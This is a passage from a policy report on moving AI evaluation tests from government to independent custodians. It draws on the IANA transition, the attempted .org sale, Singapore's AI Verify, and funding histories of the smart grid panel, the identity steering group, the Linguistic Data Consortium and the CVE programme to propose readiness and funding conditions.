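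The best part of the plan is that the clearinghouse assigns the audits, so an auditor needn't lose its next job over a harsh report. The table's "high" rating for independence rests mostly on this. The opt-in fees are weaker, because a company that expects a bad audit can stay out unless its customers, its insurers or a law require it to take part. Accrediting auditors is also a different job from maintaining the tests they run, so a clearinghouse would need its own technical staff or a separate custodian to supply the tests.

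The table's independence column measures distance from companies, not from politicians. Garcia and Siegel Singh say two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have constrained the expertise and independence of federal agencies. They conclude that Congress should make sure agencies can at least oversee private auditors. But if the White House can pressure an agency, it can also influence which auditor the agency chooses.

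In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, draws nearly the opposite lesson from *Slaughter*. He argues that since the June 2026 ruling, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president, and that an AI regulator would too. This includes the Treasury's FINRA-style body, which would report to a Treasury official. He would prefer an independent board to write the standard and a corps of auditors to check that each company has followed it.

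His model is international accounting. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies set up a committee in London, which he describes as a club for its first 25 years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

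This design suits an evaluation protocol well. The board is small enough to move quickly, its members don't depend on the goodwill of the companies being tested, and governments can block an unsuitable member but can't rewrite a standard. But independence took 28 years, and it came only after a public agency that could withhold recognition of the board's work insisted on it. An AI board would need a comparable authority. Gadinis acknowledges that the SEC now also answers to the president, so an American veto on appointments would be political. Sharing the veto among several countries' regulators would dilute that political influence, which is a reason to make an AI board international from the start.

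Keeping members' skills current is also difficult. An accountant who leaves a firm still knows accounting five years later, but someone who leaves an AI company may be out of date within a year. Short terms would help, though members who expect to return to industry have a reason to treat it leniently.

Existing nonprofits avoid the long start-up. According to Gadinis, METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four companies at once for a month in spring 2026. So a nonprofit can work fast and companies will trust it with their secrets, though such access requires their consent. Few nonprofits can hold state secrets, so their secrecy rating is only "medium". A committee that anyone may join can't hold secret test items at all. Government is better able to keep test items secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme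 that tests AI models on blind datasets.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders, gives some practical tests of independence for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The evaluators should have full editorial control, and no payment should depend on what they find. AI companies should not own or govern them, or give them significant other business. The Frontier Model Forum could not meet the condition on governance.

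The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. That is a good argument against letting only one custodian run tests, even if a single body keeps the protocol.

Any of these systems could still reassure people too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

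### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore has moved an AI testing toolkit into a foundation. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed AI Verify and in June 2023 launched the AI Verify Foundation to look after it. The foundation is a not-for-profit company that IMDA wholly owns. Its first "premier members", who help to set its direction, were IMDA and six companies, including Google, IBM and Microsoft.

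The government therefore kept ownership of the foundation and steers it jointly with industry. As owner, IMDA would presumably have to cover any shortfall or let the foundation shrink, so the arrangement hasn't tested whether such a body can survive without the state. IMDA also still helps write guidance, and has published a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The foundation has the software, including Moonshot, which includes many public benchmarks. This is close to the division between software and specifications that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, except that some of the companies helping to steer the foundation also sell AI systems.

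The AI Verify Foundation has since moved beyond looking after tools. Under its *AI Tester Accreditation*, it assesses firms that test generative AI applications. Accredited firms get formal recognition, introductions to possible clients and a chance to contribute to standards. Clients still choose their own testers, so the scheme lacks the main protection in Garcia and Siegel Singh's plan. Testing firms bring practical knowledge to the standards, but they also gain from standards that require more testing.

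AI Verify is a useful model for a first stage, in which government brings in outside contributors but keeps control. It is weak evidence about a full handoff, because the government never handed it over.

### What the international network can hold

The network's members are government institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

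The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they build or run it, and explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results. Evaluators should also check the quality of their work, for example by reading transcripts, and match the test conditions to the purpose. They should report each evaluation separately, state the uncertainty, write headline findings that a non-specialist can follow, and consider different languages and cultures. The members did not settle how much to disclose about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

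The first full guidance document followed in July, around a meeting in Seoul. It covers how outside evaluators should run existing tests that a computer can grade. Under the guidance, evaluators should use the same scoring criteria and graders for all models, but may vary the prompts when the aim is to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may understate another's ability. If they adjust prompts between runs, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. They should also check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

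This first NAAIMES document does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents, safeguards, a model's tendencies and human uplift, although NAAIMES says many of the practices apply to agents too. The cyber range, the biological-weapons study and the agent protocol therefore fall at least partly outside its scope. Agents are the next topic, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

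The International Network of AI Safety Institutes can share standards much more easily than it can look after them. Its *Mission statement* (2024) calls it a forum and says its members "plan" to cooperate in line with their own mandates. The statement gives the network no power to bind a member and mentions no staff or budget. Members also bring national aims. The US agency NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" there. Governments do this in every international body, but it makes the network unlikely to be neutral about a threshold that would hurt one member's companies.

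Secret test items would be even harder to share. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian contribution to the network's work, argues for as much openness as possible. According to UK AISI's summary, the exceptions include datasets on cyber-attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and insights into jailbreaks.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members seek consensus on safety practices, particularly the safety frameworks that companies publish. The 2026 guidance concentrates on measurement, where agreement is easier and doesn't commit anyone to a view of how much risk is acceptable.

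The network is also made up of the same governments whose withdrawal would make a custodian necessary. The other nine institutes could keep the shared guidance going if one closed, but if several closed, nobody would be left to write it. Even a single departure could hurt, since the July document builds on a NIST draft and repeatedly refers readers to it for detail.

For the agent protocol, the best recipient is probably a small independent board of the kind Gadinis describes, or an existing nonprofit that could grow into one, with no funding from the companies being tested. The network could circulate the protocol's text abroad while its members still have institutes to do the work. ISO could adopt parts of the protocol later, once those parts no longer change every few months. Until such a board exists, a foundation that government still owns, as with AI Verify, is a workable temporary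 home.

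## Setting the conditions for transfer: the internet's names and numbers

A planner who has picked a recipient still has to decide when it is ready and what should happen if it later performs badly. The US government faced both problems when it stopped supervising the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) functions, the central record-keeping that lets the internet work as one network. The handoff took 18 years and ended on 1 October 2016.

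IANA keeps three kinds of records. The protocol records list the codes that programs use to interpret each other's messages. The number records show which blocks of IP addresses belong to each of five regional registries, which pass them on to networks. The root zone, the file at the top of the domain name system, records who runs .com, .org, .uk and every other ending. A mistake in the root zone can make every domain name under an ending unreachable.

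### From Network Solutions to ICANN

From 1993 the company Network Solutions had a government-granted monopoly on registering names in .com, .net and .org, under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. Complaints about the lack of competition grew as the web grew. In July 1997 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to privatise the management of domain names in a way that increased competition and brought in other countries. A draft policy, summarised in the Federal Register (1998), proposed a new nonprofit whose board would represent different regions and functions.

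Private groups formed that nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), in 1998. In November the Commerce Department signed an agreement with ICANN but did not hand over the job outright. The part of the department that managed the transfer was the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). According to its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016), the agreement set out a process for designing and testing ways of working until ICANN could show that it had the skill and resources. The University of Southern California, which had kept the IANA records under military research contracts, let ICANN take on its key staff and intellectual property and use its computers. In 2000 NTIA gave ICANN a contract to run the functions at no cost to the government. NTIA signed further contracts over the next decade and opened the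 job to competition before ICANN won it again in 2012.

The early years went badly. *Net privatization is caught in standoff* (Jackson, 1999) reported that the Department of Commerce, Network Solutions and ICANN were still arguing over how to open registration to competition, while Congress and internet users criticised ICANN itself. The Department of Commerce (1999) assured a congressional committee that it too wanted a corporation whose decision-making "protects against capture by a self-interested faction". Three years later, Guerrero (2002) told senators in *Internet Management*, testimony for Congress's audit office, GAO, that limited progress had left the outcome uncertain. If the government had withdrawn then, it would have left the records with a body that Congress's auditors doubted.

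By 2014 the government did little of the daily work. When the operator of a domain asked for a change to the root zone, ICANN checked the request, NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed the agreed procedure, and Verisign, the successor to Network Solutions, edited the file. NTIA did not judge whether the change was wise, and it had no role in managing the number and protocol records. Its influence came mainly from the contract, which it could award to another organization.

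### The conditions of March 2014

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up this role, and asked ICANN to bring together the people affected to write a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to:

- support the multistakeholder model, in which companies, governments, researchers and civil society all take part in decisions;
- keep the domain name system secure and stable;
- meet the needs of the customers who use IANA's services;
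- keep the internet open.

NTIA also said it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental body. In these conditions, NTIA described the results it required and left the design to people who knew the system.

ICANN was therefore organising the debate about its own supervision. CircleID (2014) reported a warning from Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar then at Syracuse University, that ICANN wanted autonomy like any other organisation and that the internet community would need other forces to keep it in check. A separate coordinating group reduced the conflict of interest by asking the customers of each set of records to write their own proposal.

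The customers for numbers and protocols wanted little change. ARIN's *IANA Stewardship Transition Completed* (2016) reports that the five regional registries signed a service agreement with ICANN, to take effect when the government's contract ended. The IETF, which writes the protocols, kept the memorandum it had used for over a decade and asked ICANN to acknowledge that the protocol records were in the public domain.

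The domain name community asked for much more. It wanted a new company to run the root zone work, and it made its proposal conditional on reforms to ICANN's own governance, which a second working group was drafting. This was good bargaining because ICANN wanted the government's contract to end, and the community was better placed to demand new powers over ICANN's board before that happened.

All this took longer than NTIA had planned. The contract was due to expire on 30 September 2015. In May 2015 NTIA asked the working groups how long they needed, and they estimated that they needed until at least September 2016. NTIA's *An Update on the IANA Transition* announced a one-year extension and noted that the contract allowed up to three more years if necessary. By the time the groups submitted their plan in March 2016, participants had worked more than 26,000 hours on it and held more than 600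 meetings and calls. An AI institute that starts planning when its budget is running out would not have this extra time.

### Ninety days in parallel, and a lawsuit

Removing NTIA's approval step meant changing the system that edits the root zone. ICANN and Verisign built a copy of the system without that step and fed every real request into both versions. They had to run the two side by side for 90 consecutive days, and ICANN said any unexplained difference between the resulting files would restart the count. Verisign published a comparison every day.

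The trial ran from 6 April to 5 July 2016. Verisign and ICANN's *Final Report on Parallel Testing of Post-Transition Root Zone Management System* (2016) records 208 change requests, with identical files from both systems every time. The two organisations then kept both versions running until the handoff. The trial was strong evidence that the software worked, but it couldn't test how ICANN's board would behave once the government had no contract to take away.

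Shortly before the contract expired, Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued to stop the handoff. They argued that it was an illegal transfer of government property without approval from Congress, and that it would leave them subject to ICANN's "unchecked control", as UPI (2016) reported. In 2000, GAO's *Department of Commerce* had found it unclear whether a transfer would include government property and whether the department had the authority to hand any over. Years later, GAO still called the matter "a case of first impression", meaning that no court had decided it.

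On 30 September, Judge George Hanks refused to block the handoff. In his order, quoted by Domain Name Wire, he found that the states had only speculated about what might happen, and that any past harm by ICANN had occurred under the same oversight they wanted to preserve. The contract expired at midnight. But refusing an emergency order didn't settle who owned what, and a judge who saw the risks differently could have stopped the 30-month process on its last day.

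### Powers over the new custodian

The reforms separated policy from record-keeping. ICANN still oversees policy on domain names, but its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers has performed the IANA functions since October 2016, according to Digital Watch's *IANA stewardship transition* (2016). A committee of customers monitors the affiliate's service. If the affiliate fails and no other remedy remains, the domain name community can move the root zone work to another operator.

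A replacement operator would need the IANA name, because users around the world look for the records under it. An operator that owned the name could make its own dismissal too disruptive to attempt, so ICANN transferred IANA's trademarks and web domain to the IETF Trust, a separate body that holds intellectual property for the internet's engineers. The Trust licenses the name back to the operator.

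ICANN's board also answers to five groups, which represent generic domains such as .com, country domains, address registries, individual users and governments. NTIA describes how the groups can overrule the board. One group files a petition, which needs the support of a second group to proceed. ICANN then holds a public forum where the groups and the board try to settle the dispute. If that fails, the groups have 21 days to vote. Three must agree to remove a single director, start a binding independent review or block a change to the bylaws. Four must agree to reject the budget or dismiss the whole board. The groups can't use any of these powers if more than one of them objects.

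The groups can enforce their decision in a California court, and the board can't abolish these powers without their consent. But any two of the five groups can block the board's dismissal by declining to support it, so a faction with firm allies in two of them is fairly safe.

Independent review has narrower grounds. A standing panel of legal and technical experts hears claims that the board broke its bylaws, the operating company broke its contract, or ICANN wrongly withheld documents. The panel may not be able to review a foolish decision that complies with the bylaws.

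### The attempted sale of .org

The next serious test concerned the .org domain registry, not the IANA records. In 2002 ICANN had chosen the Internet Society, a nonprofit, to take over .org, and the society created another nonprofit, Public Interest Registry (PIR), to run it. By 2018 PIR had annual revenue of nearly $95 million and was giving about half of it to the society.

In 2019 ICANN renewed PIR's contract and removed the limits on what it could charge for a .org name. More than 3,000 public comments had opposed this and six people had supported it, according to a letter from California's attorney general quoted by IP Twins (2020). On 13 November the Internet Society announced it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020). PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt to help finance its own purchase.

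Users of .org, many of them charities, worried about higher prices, censorship and the use of their data. They also objected to the secrecy. Marc Rotenberg, a founding board member and former chair of PIR, called it "a failure of process", as EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020) reported.

One argument for the sale was that it would have given the Internet Society an endowment of about $1 billion. Ethos and PIR also offered binding commitments, including a formula that limited price increases until June 2027 and a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to policies on free expression and user data.

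PIR's contract required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, and ICANN could not withhold that approval unreasonably. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) records three rounds of questions to PIR and five extensions of the deadline. The board disliked the debt, which benefited the buyers and the seller but not .org. It also noted that PIR's own directors would have to approve the members of the Stewardship Council, so the owners could control the body meant to restrain them. And it saw no evidence that PIR needed to become a for-profit company to pursue the improvements that Ethos promised.

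California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had authority over ICANN because it is a California nonprofit. His office sent ICANN a subpoena in January 2020. On 15 April, Becerra urged ICANN to reject the sale and promised "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits. The board refused consent on 30 April. It said the letter was one factor but did not determine the outcome. That may be true, because the board had been asking hard questions since December. But approving the sale would have risked a fight with the attorney general who supervised it.

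Ethos complained that the refusal set a dangerous precedent for the industry. The complaint is partly reasonable, because ICANN's mission is to keep the name system stable, yet its board was judging a buyer's financing, investors and exit plans. Companies that run other domains could fairly ask how far such judgements might extend. The board had already said that its reasons were specific to .org and did not imply an objection to private equity.

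The sale failed because of a contract clause and a state's power over charities, not because of the community powers that had taken two years to negotiate. Those powers apply to ICANN's board. The Internet Society and PIR were separate organisations, which the five groups could not remove or overrule.

### Trust, speed and capture after the transfer

The best evidence on ICANN's legitimacy since 2016 comes from interviews with 467 insiders and 62 people who work on internet governance elsewhere. Jongen and Scholte (2021), in *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, asked them to rate their confidence in ICANN from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). Staff averaged 3.11, board members 3.00, other participants 2.45 and the outsiders 2.18. Business, civil society and technical participants gave almost the same scores, and government participants gave slightly higher ones, even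 though ICANN gives governments a secondary role.

A parallel survey covered 860 political and social leaders outside internet policy. About half gave no opinion on ICANN. The rest ranked it fifth of 14 global institutions, just ahead of the World Bank and the World Trade Organization.

These are respectable results, but without a matching survey from before 2016, they can't show that the handoff increased trust. The interviews also ended a few months before the Internet Society announced the .org sale. And people who have lost faith in an organisation tend to stop attending its meetings, which would raise the average among those who remain.

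Critics argue that bodies like ICANN favour powerful interests, while defenders consider them fairer and more inclusive than talks between governments. *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance* (Jongen and Scholte, 2022) found that large majorities of ICANN's participants saw substantial inequalities of influence, especially between regions and between speakers of different languages, and many thought this was a problem. Yet these concerns were almost never associated with lower belief in ICANN's legitimacy, even among disadvantaged groups. Participants cared more about matters such as accountability and whether ICANN solved problems. So participants could regard a custodian of AI tests as legitimate even while a few of them dominated it, and a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to detect that dominance.

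The handoff was strong on participation and procedure, because the customers wrote the plan and outsiders could follow the trial. ICANN's legitimacy looks weaker in the 2019 price decision, when it invited comments and then decided against nearly all of them.

How quickly the system responds depends on the task. Verisign published an updated root zone twice a day, and the handoff did not slow that down. Governance decisions take far longer. The .org decision took five and a half months, and ending the government's role took 18 years. Those delays were tolerable because the records kept working in the meantime.

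The evidence of capture is mixed. Removing the price limits suited the registry, and most commenters opposed it. But Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence of the industry's intent and action, which the comment totals don't provide. The board's refusal of the .org deal counts against strong capture, because the deal was worth over a billion dollars to an organisation the board had worked with for nearly 20 years.

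However, the original complaint about monopoly has continued since the handoff. Verisign still runs .com, under a separate agreement with NTIA. *A Call for .Com-petition*, a campaign document the American Economic Liberties Project produced before an August 2024 renewal deadline, calculated that annual increases of 7% would raise the price of a .com name to $13.45, more than 71% above its level before 2018. The group wanted NTIA to end the agreement. Its claim that this is over triple a fair price depends on its own analysis of Verisign's accounts, but moving the central records to a new custodian clearly did not create competition in .com.

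### Readiness conditions for an AI custodian

The IANA case suggests that a government should hand over a test only when the recipient meets stated conditions, and should postpone the handover if the recipient hasn't met them. The table lists possible conditions for AI evaluations. Several go further than the IANA plan, either because of what happened with .org or because AI tests are harder to check.

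| Condition | Evidence that the custodian meets it |
|---|---|
| Experience | It has run and revised the test under a government contract, with the original design records and some of the original staff |
| Parallel running | It and the government have separately tested the same models for two full cycles, with no unexplained difference |
| Repair | It has found and fixed a fault that government testers planted, within an agreed time |
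| Separable assets | A third party holds the test's name, software rights and a secure copy of the items, and can license them to a successor |
| Removal | People who rely on the results can dismiss directors and reject a budget, and a court will enforce their decision |
| Review | An outside panel can see the relevant documents and overturn decisions that break the custodian's rules |
| Ownership | The custodian can't be sold, merged or turned into a for-profit company without a public authority's written consent |
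| Legal authority | Government lawyers have settled what the government owns and who may transfer it |
| Money | It has secure funding for its first years that doesn't depend on the results of its tests |

The ownership condition should be stricter than the clause in PIR's contract. ICANN had to show that its refusal was reasonable, which is hard for a small organisation facing a wealthy buyer. An AI agreement could put the burden of proof on the buyer and treat silence as a refusal. It should also cover any company to which the custodian delegates the work, since the .org sale concerned PIR, which ran .org under contract to ICANN. Government will also want a way to take the test back if these protections fail.

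Parallel running needs more adaptation than anything else in the table. A cycle here means one round of testing current models, reporting the results and revising the test. The first cycle would show that the custodian can follow the government's instructions. The second should use a version of the test that the custodian has revised on its own, because its main job will be keeping up with models that the present test can't measure.

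ICANN and Verisign could demand identical files because each request had one correct outcome, but an AI agent may finish a cyber range on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model succeeds half the time and the government and the custodian each run it 20 times, chance alone would often put their success rates 15 percentage points apart, and even a 30-point gap would be only borderline evidence of a real difference. With 200 attempts each, a 10-point gap would be about equally strong evidence. The two sides therefore need to agree beforehand on the number of attempts and the size of the gap that restarts the count. They should also compare logs, since they could reach the same score while disagreeing about which successes involved cheating.

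The root zone was also public and changed slowly during the trial, by about two requests a day. Anyone could check Verisign's comparisons against the published file. Outsiders can't do that with held-out test items, so an independent group with access to both sets of results would have to certify the comparison. AI models change quickly, so cycles of a few months would be better than longer ones, even if each covers fewer models. If two cycles take a year, the models tested in the first may be obsolete before the second ends, and a custodian could pass with a test that no longer matters.

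The most serious flaw in the analogy is that AI companies have different interests from IANA's customers. A company that runs a domain wants its entry in the root zone to be correct and will complain quickly if it is wrong. IANA therefore has thousands of customers checking its work, and their interests mostly match the public's. An AI company has much less reason to report an error that makes its model look safe than one that makes it look dangerous. The IANA plan let customers replace the operator. If the tested companies had that power, they could dismiss a strict tester, so it should go to people whom a misleading result would harm, such as governments that use the scores, buyers of AI systems, and insurers.

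NTIA also gave up very little discretion in 2016, because its role in the root zone was to confirm that others had followed the rules. Government testers, by contrast, decide what to measure, how hard to push a model and how to interpret an odd result. A custodian can pass two parallel cycles and still make those choices badly in the third. The few testers who stay in government could catch those poor choices by repeating a sample of the custodian's tests.

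Separable assets, an ownership clause and modest funding would probably be enough for a public coding benchmark, because anyone can copy and rerun it. The agent-testing protocol needs nearly every condition in the table, since an unannounced change to its computing cap could make every model look safer.

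## Paying for the work after public money falls away

A custodian can meet every condition at the handoff and still fail a few years later because nobody wants to pay for maintenance, which is harder to fund than a launch. The companies being tested are usually the ones with the most money to spend on AI tests. Four earlier programmes had to find new funding or nearly lost what they had, and how they fared depended mostly on who needed the product and whether anyone could get it without paying.

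### The smart grid panel

A smart grid is an electricity network whose meters, substations and appliances exchange data. In 2007 Congress gave NIST the main responsibility for coordinating the standards that let such devices work together, and in late 2009 NIST set up the Smart Grid Interoperability Panel to do this with industry. The panel looked for gaps in the standards, asked existing standards bodies to fill them rather than writing standards itself, and kept a catalogue of standards that its members had reviewed and approved by vote.

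NIST paid an engineering firm, EnerNex, to run the panel, but volunteers did most of the technical work. EnerNex (2013) counted more than 2,000 volunteers and over 100,000 hours of their work in a little over three years, roughly the output of 17 full-time staff.

NIST's exact spending is unclear. NettedAutomation's *SGIP will migrate to SGIP 2.0 in January 2013* (2012), a post on an engineering firm's blog, put the cost of the administrator at $5 to 7 million a year, much of it from the 2009 economic stimulus. The published contracts add up to less. In August 2009, NIST estimated the first at about $8.5 million over up to two years. The award notice for the second, NIST's *Smart Grid Interoperability Plan (SGIP), Phases 2 and 3* (2011), lists $2.99 million. EnerNex's role ended in early 2013, so the two contracts average about $3.2 million a year. NIST may have added money later, but the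 blog post is the only source for the higher figure.

NIST had planned from the start for the panel to support itself. Capkun (2012), in *Smart Grid Interoperability Panel transitioning to self-financed legal entity*, reported that the original panel was not a legal entity, so it could not sign contracts or raise revenue. Its board voted in July 2012 to create a nonprofit funded by dues, sponsorships and grants. Organisations that had taken part for free would now pay according to their type and size.

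The new body took over fully in April 2013, and its first year went well. McDonald (2014), in *Laying the foundation for a 21st century grid*, wrote that membership rose from 88 organisations to well over 200 during 2013. McDonald chaired the board and was recruiting at the time, but NIST's *Smart Grid National Coordination* broadly supports this account. It reports over 190 members by May 2013 and more than $1 million in dues, which was over half of the panel's funding. According to NIST (2013), its outside advisers called the shared arrangement "a sustainable model" when the nonprofit was only a few months old.

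NIST kept paying, but less each time:

| Period | NIST's support for the panel | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 to early 2013 | About $11.5 million in two published contracts | About $3.2 million (the blog post gives $5 to 7 million) |
| April 2013 to September 2015 | Up to $2.75 million offered | At most $1.1 million |
| 2016 to 2018 | $2.1 million awarded | $0.7 million |

The middle row shows the maximum NIST (2013) announced before it chose a recipient, so the panel may have received less. The last award was worth about a fifth as much per year as the published early contracts, or 10 to 14% of the blog's figure. In the panel's announcement, *Smart Grid Interoperability Panel (SGIP) wins NIST funding opportunity* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2015), its chief executive promised a "self-sustaining, ongoing process beyond the funding period".

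NIST's *Smart Grid Interoperability Standards Cooperative Agreement Program* (2015) set out payments of about $900,000 in the first year, $700,000 in the second and $500,000 in the third, with a possible two-year renewal at no more than $400,000 a year. It also asked the recipient for a plan to finance itself.

Tax filings in ProPublica's *Sgip 20 Inc* show that the panel's total revenue was $2.27 million in 2014, $1.84 million in 2015 and $1.87 million in 2016. If NIST paid the full $900,000 in 2016, it supplied nearly half of the panel's income in the third full year after the handoff. Other payers would then have had to raise their contributions by about 40% within two years to keep revenue level as the grant shrank. Membership, however, was falling. TTC (2017), a Japanese standards body that tracked the panel, listed 112 members in 2017.

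The panel merged into the Smart Electric Power Alliance (SEPA), a much larger industry nonprofit, in spring 2017, with more than half of the award period left. The panel was solvent. It had run a surplus in each of the previous three years and held reserves equal to about five months of spending. But executive pay alone made up 21% of its spending in 2016, and a small organization can't easily spread that kind of cost. SEPA already had a chief executive, an events business and 1,000 members.

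The Smart Grid Interoperability Panel's work survived in a smaller form after the panel merged with the Smart Electric Power Alliance (SEPA). Daily Energy Insider's *Smart Electric Power Alliance finalizes merger with Smart Grid Interoperability Panel* reported that all of the panel's staff moved to SEPA and kept working on their projects. The panel's members had voted five more standards into its catalogue in March 2017, according to SEPA's *CATALOG OF STANDARDS ENTRIES APPROVED BY SGIP STAKEHOLDERS* (2017), so the panel was still approving standards until the end. NIST then switched to grants for specific technical jobs. In 2020 it was paying for the catalogue and a new list of test programmes, according to T&D World's *SEPA Releases Industry Shortcut for Smart Grid Test Programs* (2020).

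Industry took over part of the cost for a while, but NIST ended up paying for the least glamorous part again. Utilities and manufacturers plainly benefited from a common catalogue, but each could use it without paying dues, and the same is true of a public AI benchmark.

### An identity framework and a library of language data

NIST started a second body, the Identity Ecosystem Steering Group, at about the same time. It grew out of a 2011 White House strategy for online identity, which aimed to let people prove who they were on many websites without a separate password for each. The group brought together companies, privacy advocates and public bodies to write a framework of requirements for identity services, and it opened a registry where companies could list services they had assessed themselves.

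NIST also used its identity money to fund one-year pilot projects, for which it offered about $1.25 million each in April 2013 (NIST, 2013). The pilots produced working services, which are easier for officials to defend when a budget shrinks than the documents and meetings a steering group produces.

The Kantara Initiative, a membership organisation that certifies identity services, eventually absorbed the steering group and its framework. Companies paid Kantara for assessments because some customers, including government agencies, wanted proof that a service met federal requirements. Companies benefited much less from listing themselves in the steering group's registry, since no buyer required it. Kantara's income comes from a different product, so the framework's upkeep depends on how useful Kantara finds it.

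The Linguistic Data Consortium has lasted much longer. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, started it with a grant in 1992, and the University of Pennsylvania hosts it. The consortium distributes recordings, transcripts and text collections that researchers use to build and test language software. Members pay an annual fee and receive the collections released that year, and other users buy licences for single collections.

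Those fees give the consortium private money for distribution, because laboratories can't get the data without paying. It has still relied heavily on public money for new collections, which cost far more to create than to copy, and government research programmes have continued to commission many of them.

A custodian of AI evaluation standards can't easily fund itself by selling access to test items. If it sells held-out items, they stop being secret, and if it charges for public ones, fewer outsiders will check them for errors. It could sell related services, such as help with running the software or certification that a tester followed the protocol. Certification would bring in significant income only if buyers, insurers or regulators asked for it.

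### CVE and its only funder

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that manufacturers, security firms and governments know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has managed the list since 1999. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA pays for it.

On 15 April 2025 a MITRE vice president, Yosry Barsoum, warned the CVE programme's board that the contract was about to end. Barsoum expected national databases, security tools and emergency response to suffer if the service stopped. CISA used an option that night to extend the contract. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that CISA didn't at first say how long the extension was, but it turned out to be 11 months. CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months* valued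 the contract at $57.8 million, though the contract also paid for MITRE to maintain a related list of common types of software weakness.

CISA later denied that there had been a funding shortage and blamed "a contract administration issue". That is hard to reconcile with Barsoum's statement, reported by CADE, that CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the work going. The difference mattered little to users of the list, because under either account the programme had a single funder and the public learned of the problem about a day before the contract ended.

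On 16 April, some of CVE's board members announced a possible successor, the CVE Foundation. They could act quickly because they had spent the previous year planning a move to an independent nonprofit. In its announcement, quoted in Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025), the foundation attributed long-standing concerns to the programme's dependence on US government funding. Other organisations prepared alternatives. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre began a decentralised numbering system, the EU's cybersecurity agency developed its own identifiers, and VulnCheck, a security firm, reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case MITRE stopped issuing them.

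None of them replaced MITRE. The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo as CISA, board members debate path* described two documents CISA published in September 2025 that appeared to assert its control over the programme. Board minutes from January 2026 recorded that the programme would face no "funding cliff" when the extension ended in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that the programme had apparently become a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, said CVE had previously competed for leftover money.

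The new money brought little new accountability. MITRE refused a board member's repeated requests to see the contract, and a freedom of information request had gone unanswered. The 24-member board mostly gives advice, and MITRE makes the final decisions. Once the money was safe, the foundation began to rethink its purpose, and Allor asked why they should "wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled".

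The programme's legal position was also under debate in 2026. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a plan to write CISA's responsibility for CVE into the annual defence bill. The security company runZero (2026) reported that the House Rules Committee cleared such an amendment for consideration on 29 June. CISA welcomed a legal basis for the programme, but *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials feared rigid rules would make it harder to adapt. Both positions make sense, because a statute makes a programme harder to drop by accident, but detailed rules written into it can become outdated.

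CVE needs that freedom to adapt because its workload keeps growing, and a contract that covers this year's work may not cover next year's. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reported more than 67,000 new records by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, and said AI-assisted research was speeding up discovery. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August show the board working on a pilot for AI researchers who report flaws, with CISA, MITRE and Allor present.

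The table sets the four cases side by side.

| Programme | Who paid before | Who paid after | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart grid panel | NIST, partly with stimulus money | Members and NIST, then SEPA with NIST grants | The panel lasted four years as a separate body, and its catalogue continued under SEPA |
| Identity steering group | NIST | Kantara, from its own income | Kantara absorbed the group and its framework |
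| Linguistic Data Consortium | DARPA | Members and licence buyers, with government paying for many new collections | Distribution has continued for more than 30 years |
| CVE list | CISA | CISA | MITRE never stopped work, and several organisations prepared rival systems |

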